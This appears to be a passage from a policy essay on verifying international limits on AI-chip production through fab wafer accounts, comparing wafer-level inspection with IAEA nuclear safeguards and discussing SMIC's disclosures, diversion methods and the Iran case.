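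Recent figures from SMIC, China's largest foundry, show the uses and limits of such disclosures. The table combines the company's 2025 results, from KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins*, with two quarters of 2026. The quarterly figures come from two Chinese news reports, 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) and 文's *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026). All wafers are 8-inch equivalents. The last row is calculated from capacity at the end of each quarter, assuming that capacity grew steadily during 2025.

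| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold | About 9.7 million | 2,869,500 | 3,033,700 |
| Monthly capacity at the end | About 1.06 million | 1,096,500 | 1,116,800 |
| Utilization that SMIC reported | 93.5% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Wafers sold divided by capacity | About 80% | 87% | 91% |

SMIC defines utilization as the wafers it produced divided by its estimated capacity for the quarter. At 97.3% utilization, it would have produced about 3.26 million wafers in the third quarter, 226,000 more than it sold. The difference is equivalent to about 100,000 wafers of 300 mm, more than the example fab starts in a quarter.

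The gap need not mean that SMIC did anything improper. Some of the wafers may have gone into stock, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the same calculation for 2025 leaves nearly 1.6 million wafers unsold, or about two months of sales. SMIC was adding machines throughout the period, and its estimate of quarterly capacity may leave out newly arrived machines. SMIC may also count engineering wafers as production. The published figures don't show what caused the gap, so an inspector would need SMIC's own reconciliation of wafers started, produced and sold.

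The quarterly results are unaudited, and they combine all the company's fabs. A foundry that wanted to hide wafers from both inspectors and investors would also have to leave out the revenue from them. That might not be difficult, since 3,600 finished wafers at $15,000 each would bring in $54 million a year, while SMIC's sales in the third quarter alone were $3.19 billion.

### More than 100% full

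Published figures sometimes imply that a company has made more wafers than its capacity allows. According to Solid State Technology, TSMC's utilization was above 100% in every quarter of 2000. It reached 107% in the third quarter and fell to 41% a year later, after demand collapsed. Jewell (2014), in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, divided the combined shipments of TSMC and UMC by their combined capacity and got more than 100% for two quarters of 2014. Jewell attributed such results to differences in definition and timing.

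Timing is the simpler of the two. If the example fab can process 32,900 wafers a month, its quarterly capacity is 98,700. Suppose it finishes 98,000 wafers in one quarter and ships them all, along with 4,000 finished wafers it already had in stock. Its shipments are 102,000, or 103% of capacity, although its machines never exceeded their limit.

The definition of capacity causes larger differences, because the number of wafers a fab can process depends on what it makes. If lithography is the bottleneck and the planners based the figure of 32,900 on products needing 40 exposures per wafer, the machines can perform 1,316,000 exposures a month. If customers then switch to products needing 36, the same machines can finish about 36,560 wafers, or 111% of the official capacity. Postponing maintenance can also raise output above the official capacity for a while.

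Published capacity is therefore a poor upper limit for what a fab could secretly produce. At the example fab, even the published figure leaves room for nearly ten times as many hidden wafers as a 1% diversion would need, and the change to simpler products would add room for 3,660 more wafers.

After SICAS ended, analysts estimating the industry's overall utilization had to work with gaps much wider than these. In 2014 Jewell had a figure above 100% for the two Taiwanese foundries and one close to 70% for plants in the United States. The US figure came from the Federal Reserve, which didn't disclose how many companies had contributed or which ones. Jewell reasoned that the world figure must lie between the two, and estimated it at over 80%.

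### When governments ask

Governments can ask for data that companies won't give a trade association, though asking has not always been enough to get it. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent a questionnaire covering the whole supply chain. It asked chip makers about their products, stocks, order backlogs and largest customers. Replies were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other ways to obtain the data.

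More than 150 companies and other organizations replied by November. TSMC also replied, but said it had disclosed no data about specific customers. The department published a summary in January 2022, which found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to fewer than five in 2021. The exercise achieved its purpose of describing the shortage, but TSMC's omission matters more for a treaty. A breakdown by customer might have drawn attention to Sophgo's orders, and TSMC withheld it even from the government of its most important market.

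Japan has a stronger system. Its economy ministry, METI, surveys factories every month under the Statistics Act, as METI's *Indices of Industrial Production (Preliminary Report)* (2012) notes. METI's *Yearbook of Machinery Statistics* (2012) thanks companies for cooperating with the 2011 survey, but the act obliges them to answer official surveys of this rank. It provides for fines of up to 500,000 yen and lets officials enter a business and examine its books. It also restricts the use of the answers for anything but statistics.

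That last protection would make it hard for a government to hand existing survey returns to treaty inspectors, because companies gave the information on the understanding that nobody would use it to police them. A treaty would need a separate law, even in a country where factories already report their output every month.

Compulsory figures change after publication too. In April 2011, METI made its yearly revision of the production indices, covering figures back to January 2010. A treaty would have to allow such honest corrections and set a deadline for fabs to make them, after which inspectors would treat changes as suspicious.

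Under the European Union's Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission monitors the supply chain mostly with information that companies volunteer. In a declared supply crisis, it can require companies to report their production capacity and fine them up to 300,000 euros for a false answer. The maximum fine is roughly the price of one lot of finished advanced wafers, so it would not deter a foundry that stood to gain more by lying.

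The table compares these sources on the points that matter most for a wafer account.

| Source | Does it cover single fabs? | Does it count actual starts? | Does anyone check the figures? | Can companies leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICAS, 1994–2011 | No, only world totals | Yes | No check described | Yes |
| SEMI's and TechInsights' databases | Yes | No, mainly capacity | Only the analysts | They can refuse to help, but not to be listed |
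| OECD database | Yes, but it publishes only totals | No, maximum capacity | Partly, against filings and interviews | As above |
| SMIC's quarterly results | No | No, output and sales | Not audited | It could stop giving wafer figures |
| US questionnaire, 2021 | No | No | No systematic check | Yes |
| METI's monthly survey | Yes, but it publishes only totals | No, output | Officials may examine the books | No |
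| EU crisis powers | If the Commission asks | No, capacity | Fines for false answers | No |

### What a treaty would have to change

None of these sources gives the actual starts of a named fab, so inspectors would have no independent history to compare with a fab's first declaration. If the example fab declared 30,000 starts a month but had really been starting 33,000 for years, inspectors could not detect the difference from public records. The agreement should require fabs to hand over totals from their own software covering several years before it took effect, along with the suppliers' old delivery records. An operator could falsify the early figures too, but would have had to plan further ahead.

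SICAS members reported wafer starts every quarter for 17 years, using common definitions across several countries, which answers the likely objection that reporting is too much work. Most members had to report on many more fabs than the few that make AI chips. Reporting monthly figures for each fab would take more work, though a fab's software already produces them.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. SICAS solved it by pooling companies' figures, but under a treaty, pooling would hide very little when one company makes most of the chips concerned. Each fab's figures would have to go to inspectors separately, under rules that punish leaks. TSMC reported to confidential collectors for years before it left, and McClean said it left because it no longer wanted such detailed information published. That suggests TSMC might accept a confidential declaration more readily than a public one, but it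 has never had to make that choice.

Other governments would still want to know whether total production was below the cap. If they saw the exact total, they could estimate TSMC's output closely. Inspectors could instead report only that production was under the cap, or publish the total a year late, when it would be less useful to competitors. Either option would require governments to trust the inspectors more than if they could add up the figures themselves.

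Governments should also have a duty to report, backed by national laws that bind every fab on their territory. When TSMC left SICAS, UMC had a good reason to follow, and within a year the program had ended. Under a treaty, a company could not leave on its own, and a government that allowed it to stop reporting would be violating the treaty. The law would need penalties proportional to the value of the wafers, since a fine equal to the price of 25 wafers would be a minor business expense.

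Each declaration should come with a reconciliation to the company's published accounts. For a company like SMIC, this would begin with the wafers started at each fab, subtract scrap and unfinished wafers, and end with the number sold to customers. An outside auditor could sign it once a year. The auditor would not look for hidden wafers, but managers would be giving the same figures to inspectors and investors, and in many countries they could go to prison for making false statements to investors.

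## Where does the comparison with nuclear material break down?

No inspectors ever checked chip makers' reports of their wafer starts. Inspectors have checked nuclear accounts since 1962, so nuclear safeguards are the obvious model for an agreement on AI chips. The model suits a fab better than it suits a nuclear plant in some ways but fits badly in others, and the remedies vary in cost and effectiveness.

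### The advantages of counting wafers

Each wafer is a separate object with its own code. Fabs already log it at every step because it is worth about $15,000 when finished, and it stays in the building for about three months. Nuclear inspectors rarely have all of these advantages. In an older article, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put the uncertainty at 1% to 10% for inspectors' radiation measurements and 0.1% to 1% for laboratory analysis. Counting whole wafers involves no such measurement error.

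The IAEA's glossary lists ways in which a government might conceal a diversion. Most have an equivalent in a fab.

| Method in a nuclear plant | Equivalent in a fab | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstate shipments or discards | Record working wafers as scrap | A check of the scrap store |
| Understate receipts or production | Leave wafer starts out of the records | A count of the line, if the wafers are still there |
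| Hide the loss in measurement error | None | Not needed |
| Borrow material from another plant during an inspection | Bring in carriers from another fab | Wafer codes that don't match the list |
| Replace missing items with dummies | Fill a carrier with blanks or test wafers | A scan of the codes and a look at the patterns |

Wafer codes make borrowing easier to detect than it is with nuclear material. A plant that is short 8 kg of plutonium powder might cover the gap with borrowed powder, because one batch can look much like another, but a borrowed wafer has the wrong code.

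The long production time also helps inspectors. The IAEA sets how often it inspects partly by how long a government would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A half-processed wafer belongs near the slow end of this range because whoever diverted it would need another advanced fab to complete it. A finished wafer needs only testing, packaging and memory, which might take a few weeks. Inspectors should therefore check finished wafers most often.

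### What is printed on the wafer?

Nuclear agreements control plutonium because almost any of it could be used in a bomb, whatever its owner plans to do with it. A blank wafer is an ordinary commodity that becomes sensitive only when a fab prints a particular pattern on it.

The contrast is less sharp for uranium. Full safeguards don't apply until uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, and enrichment makes it more dangerous. But enrichment changes only the share of uranium-235, which instruments can measure. To find out what a wafer is for, someone has to examine its pattern and know what an AI chip looks like.

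The example fab could declare 3,000 AI wafers and 27,000 phone wafers a month but print AI dies on 300 of the phone wafers. It would still start 30,000 wafers, as declared, so every count would be correct. The operator would gain as many AI dies as it would by hiding 300 starts.

Inspectors can largely fix this problem by looking at finished wafers, because the difference in die size is easy to see. Over a year, the false wafers would fill 144 of the 12,960 lots declared as phone processors. If inspectors examined one random wafer from each of about 270 lots, or about five a week, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false wafer.

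An evader could respond by dividing the AI processor into smaller dies and joining them in the package, as some designers already do. Inspectors would then have to study the layout under a microscope, and customers would worry about the confidentiality of their designs. As a compromise, inspectors could image each design in detail once, then have software compare later wafers with that image and report only whether they match.

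Some chips would be hard to classify even with the full design. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only specialized AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics processors could also be used to break an agreement. The IAEA has a similar problem with neptunium and americium, which could contribute to proliferation but are not on its statute's list of special fissionable materials. Its inspectors check that plants capable of separating these elements operate as declared. An agreement could treat fabs that make graphics processors the same way, with lighter checks than for fabs that make AI chips.

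### How many wafers are a significant quantity?

The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both values allow for manufacturing losses. Baker notes that critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much. Still, a given amount of plutonium will be about as dangerous in twenty years as it is now.

Unlike nuclear material, chips have no fixed quantity that a serious violation would require. To estimate the cost of inspections, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. That is 10 to 100 times the computation Baker cited for training the language model PaLM, which used 6,000 chips for two months, equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year.

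An agreement could instead calculate the number of wafers from the training run it wants to prevent:

W = F / (n × y × r × t)

W is the number of finished wafers, and F is the number of operations in the prohibited run. Each wafer has n dies, and a share y of them work. Each working die performs r useful operations per second, and the evader is willing to wait t seconds.

The next table starts from a run of 10²⁶ operations, an evader who can wait a year, and dies that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the per-chip speed implied by the draft agreement's figures for 16 H100s. Each wafer has 60 dies, half of which work. The changes to these starting values are all hypothetical.

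| Case | Good dies needed | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3,171 | 106 |
| The evader wants to finish in 90 days | 12,860 | 429 |
| Die yield rises to 80% | 3,171 | 66 |
| Each die is twice as fast | 1,585 | 53 |
| Better algorithms need a third as many operations | 1,057 | 35 |
| The last three changes together | 529 | 11 |

Together, the improvements cut the quantity almost tenfold, to less than half a carrier, and they could easily happen within a few years. By contrast, the IAEA's critics are arguing over a factor of two to eight that depends little on the date.

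Chips wear out and become obsolete, which gives inspectors an advantage they don't have with nuclear material. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for small thefts that add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period. Stolen plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so small losses can keep adding up long after the period ends. If chips are useful for four years, an evader who needs 106 wafers has to take about 27 a year, or slightly more than one carrier. The annual detection goal should therefore be about a quarter of the significant quantity.

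For an agreement meant to prevent runs of 10²⁶ operations, about 100 wafers of AI dies would be a reasonable initial limit. Governments should define the limit in computing power and recalculate the number of wafers every year. The wafer account wouldn't have to change, because it already records individual wafers, but physical counts would become harder. If 106 hidden wafers were on the example fab's line in five carriers, inspectors would have to open nearly 1,600 carriers for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take six sorters about 22 hours. If the quantity fell to 11 wafers, which fit in one carrier, inspectors would have to open almost every carrier in the fab.

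Regular revision therefore fixes the definition but does not make detection easier. If an agreement limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, no value works, because a single wafer can supply more than 16 chips.

### What can inspectors measure for themselves?

Nuclear material provides evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's records. Detectors can identify it by its radiation. Spent fuel makes the surrounding water glow in ultraviolet light, and Nuclear Engineering International describes viewing devices that use this glow to distinguish real fuel from dummies. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust. Particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across can contain enough uranium or plutonium for a laboratory to measure the isotopes and infer what a plant has been doing.

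Environmental sampling can expose a false account of past nuclear activity. Baker describes how inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles from human activity at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. At a fab, a laboratory can cut a wafer open, count the layers and identify the process that made it, but the wafer won't show how many others like it the fab made last month or where they went. Baker lists environmental sampling as a major difference between nuclear and AI verification, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

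The closest nuclear counterpart to a hidden lot is extra uranium that a reactor operator secretly inserts, irradiates to make plutonium and removes. The IAEA calls this misuse. The account for the declared fuel still balances, so inspectors need another way to detect the extra uranium. Candu reactors refuel while running, and Nuclear Engineering International describes counters for them that record used fuel bundles as they leave the core and enter the storage pool.

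Inspectors could install similar counters at a fab's lithography machines, which every chip has to pass through. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the example fab's 30,000 starts produce about 1.2 million wafer passes a month, and 300 hidden wafers add 12,000. A plain counter would not be enough, because reprinting 1% of the layers would also add 12,000 passes. A camera that read the code on each wafer would be much better, because it would catch missing and undeclared codes and would record a copied code more often than one wafer should produce.

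Such cameras could give inspectors an independent history of nearly every wafer, if the inspectors owned the equipment and protected its data. Nobody appears to have tried this in a fab, and companies would probably object to outside equipment beside their most valuable machines. Yet Baker's cost estimate depends on inspectors being able to verify a fab's production without interrupting it, perhaps through similar monitoring of what goes into and comes out of the machines. Otherwise, Baker warns, costs "could be much higher."

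### What happens after the saw?

Nuclear accounts track uranium as it changes from gas to powder, pellets and fuel rods. The unit can stay the same because a kilogram of uranium is still a kilogram in a different form. With a few exceptions, mainly for non-nuclear uses, the IAEA ends safeguards on material in a country only after deciding that it has been consumed, diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or become practically impossible to recover.

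A wafer account ends when the wafer is cut into dies, just before the dies become useful. The die account that takes over at that point would have to lead into a chip registry, which would start from the number of dies that pass their tests. Koopmanschap and Barten's tracking scheme likewise follows every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. The registry would need its own rule for when tracking can stop. Destruction of the chip is a clear end point. Stopping when a chip becomes obsolete is riskier, because better algorithms can make old chips useful again.

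Even a perfect chain of accounts would cover only new chips, whereas comprehensive nuclear safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including what it had before accepting them. The owners of existing AI chips are harder to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

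Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The example fab would have to hide 1% of its starts for almost three years to produce even 300,000 good dies. A wafer account can't trace the chips that are already missing, because their wafers left the fabs long ago. Governments would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and searches for hidden data centers.

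### The record of nuclear safeguards

In 2024, the IAEA applied nuclear safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Baker reviewed the system's record up to 2023. No country had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although North Korea left and then built them. Seven members without nuclear weapons had pursued them. Yet Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type that covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted only tiny amounts. Baker checked a wide range of sources and found no larger case, but acknowledged that the public wouldn't know about one that had been kept secret.

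After the international backlash to its invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's government planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor. It gave up the plan when bombing by the US-led coalition accidentally destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

The failures happened at secret facilities, which Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built without inspectors detecting them. Some of Iraq's were in buildings next to declared ones, and outsiders learned how far the program had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agreements then in use were designed to check declared plants, so governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places. Baker knew of no country that had tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under the protocol, but considered the protocol nearly untested. In three of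 the four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

Later events have neither broken nor confirmed this record. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on June 22, and inspectors left the country. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60% enrichment, the full stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

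Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where that uranium is. The IAEA warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency drew no safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in November. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month.

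Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location. Baker's finding of no known diversion still holds, but it is less reassuring when inspectors haven't been able to check a stock of this size for seventeen months.

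### How much credit do the accounts deserve?

Governments that wanted a bomb usually paid for secret plants even when they had declared ones, which suggests they expected inspectors to notice a theft from a declared plant. This pattern is good evidence for safeguards as a whole but weak evidence for accounting alone, because the IAEA uses accounts together with seals, cameras and inspections. According to Baker, the agency checked 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020. No country's record can be used to test one method without the others.

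Large reprocessing plants give some reason to doubt that precise accounting prevented the diversion of nuclear material. Their measurement errors are large, yet no diversion from them is known either. Seals and cameras may have prevented it, or the governments concerned may not have wanted a bomb.

North Korea is a better example of what accounts contribute. Soon after it accepted comprehensive safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The declaration gave inspectors a specific figure to test, but they needed their own evidence to show that it was false. A fab's wafer account would also give inspectors a figure to test if they could compare it with their own scans.

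An account quickly loses its value when inspections stop, as Iran shows, and a fab's account would lose even more. Uranium that has stayed in its container is still there to measure when inspectors return, but the example fab replaces nearly all the wafers on its line every three months. If inspectors were shut out for seventeen months, the operator could switch every wafer start to AI dies. After the first three months, it could finish up to 864,000 good dies a month, or about 12 million in total. That is more than half of the world's frontier AI chips, although the operator would struggle to get enough memory and packaging for them.

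An agreement could partly repair this weakness by treating a loss of access as a violation if it lasts more than a few days, and by having suppliers stop delivering blanks and memory until inspectors return. Stopping deliveries would work better for chips than for uranium because a fab needs constant deliveries, while Iran already had its stockpile.

### Is optimism justified?

Baker draws "qualified optimism" from the nuclear record, arguing that with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no worse than problems governments have already managed. To prepare, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could later expand.

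The argument is persuasive on cost and secrecy. Governments have accepted cameras near secret centrifuges, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors approach their missiles. The argument is less persuasive on detecting hidden production, because fabs have no equivalent of isotope measurements. Baker's illustrative system has at least five layers of defense against chips reaching and operating at undeclared sites, but those layers would be less independent than they appear if several relied on records from the same fab. Adding cameras owned by inspectors would help more than adding another report from the operator.

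Koopmanschap and Barten base their claim that production tracking is technically sufficient today on the small number of suppliers. This is an advantage over uranium, which comes from many more sources. They also argue that tracking remains effective as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because it follows each chip individually. That is true of chips that enter the records, but hidden lots become harder to find by physical count as they get smaller, unless scanners read every wafer's code.

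Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible eventually, as a violation comes to require less computing power, but they think hidden data centers will still be the more pressing problem because fabs are larger and easier to find. Their last resort for declared fabs is a halt to production, which a government would have to order. They explicitly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis. In July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, even though the agency insists that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement.
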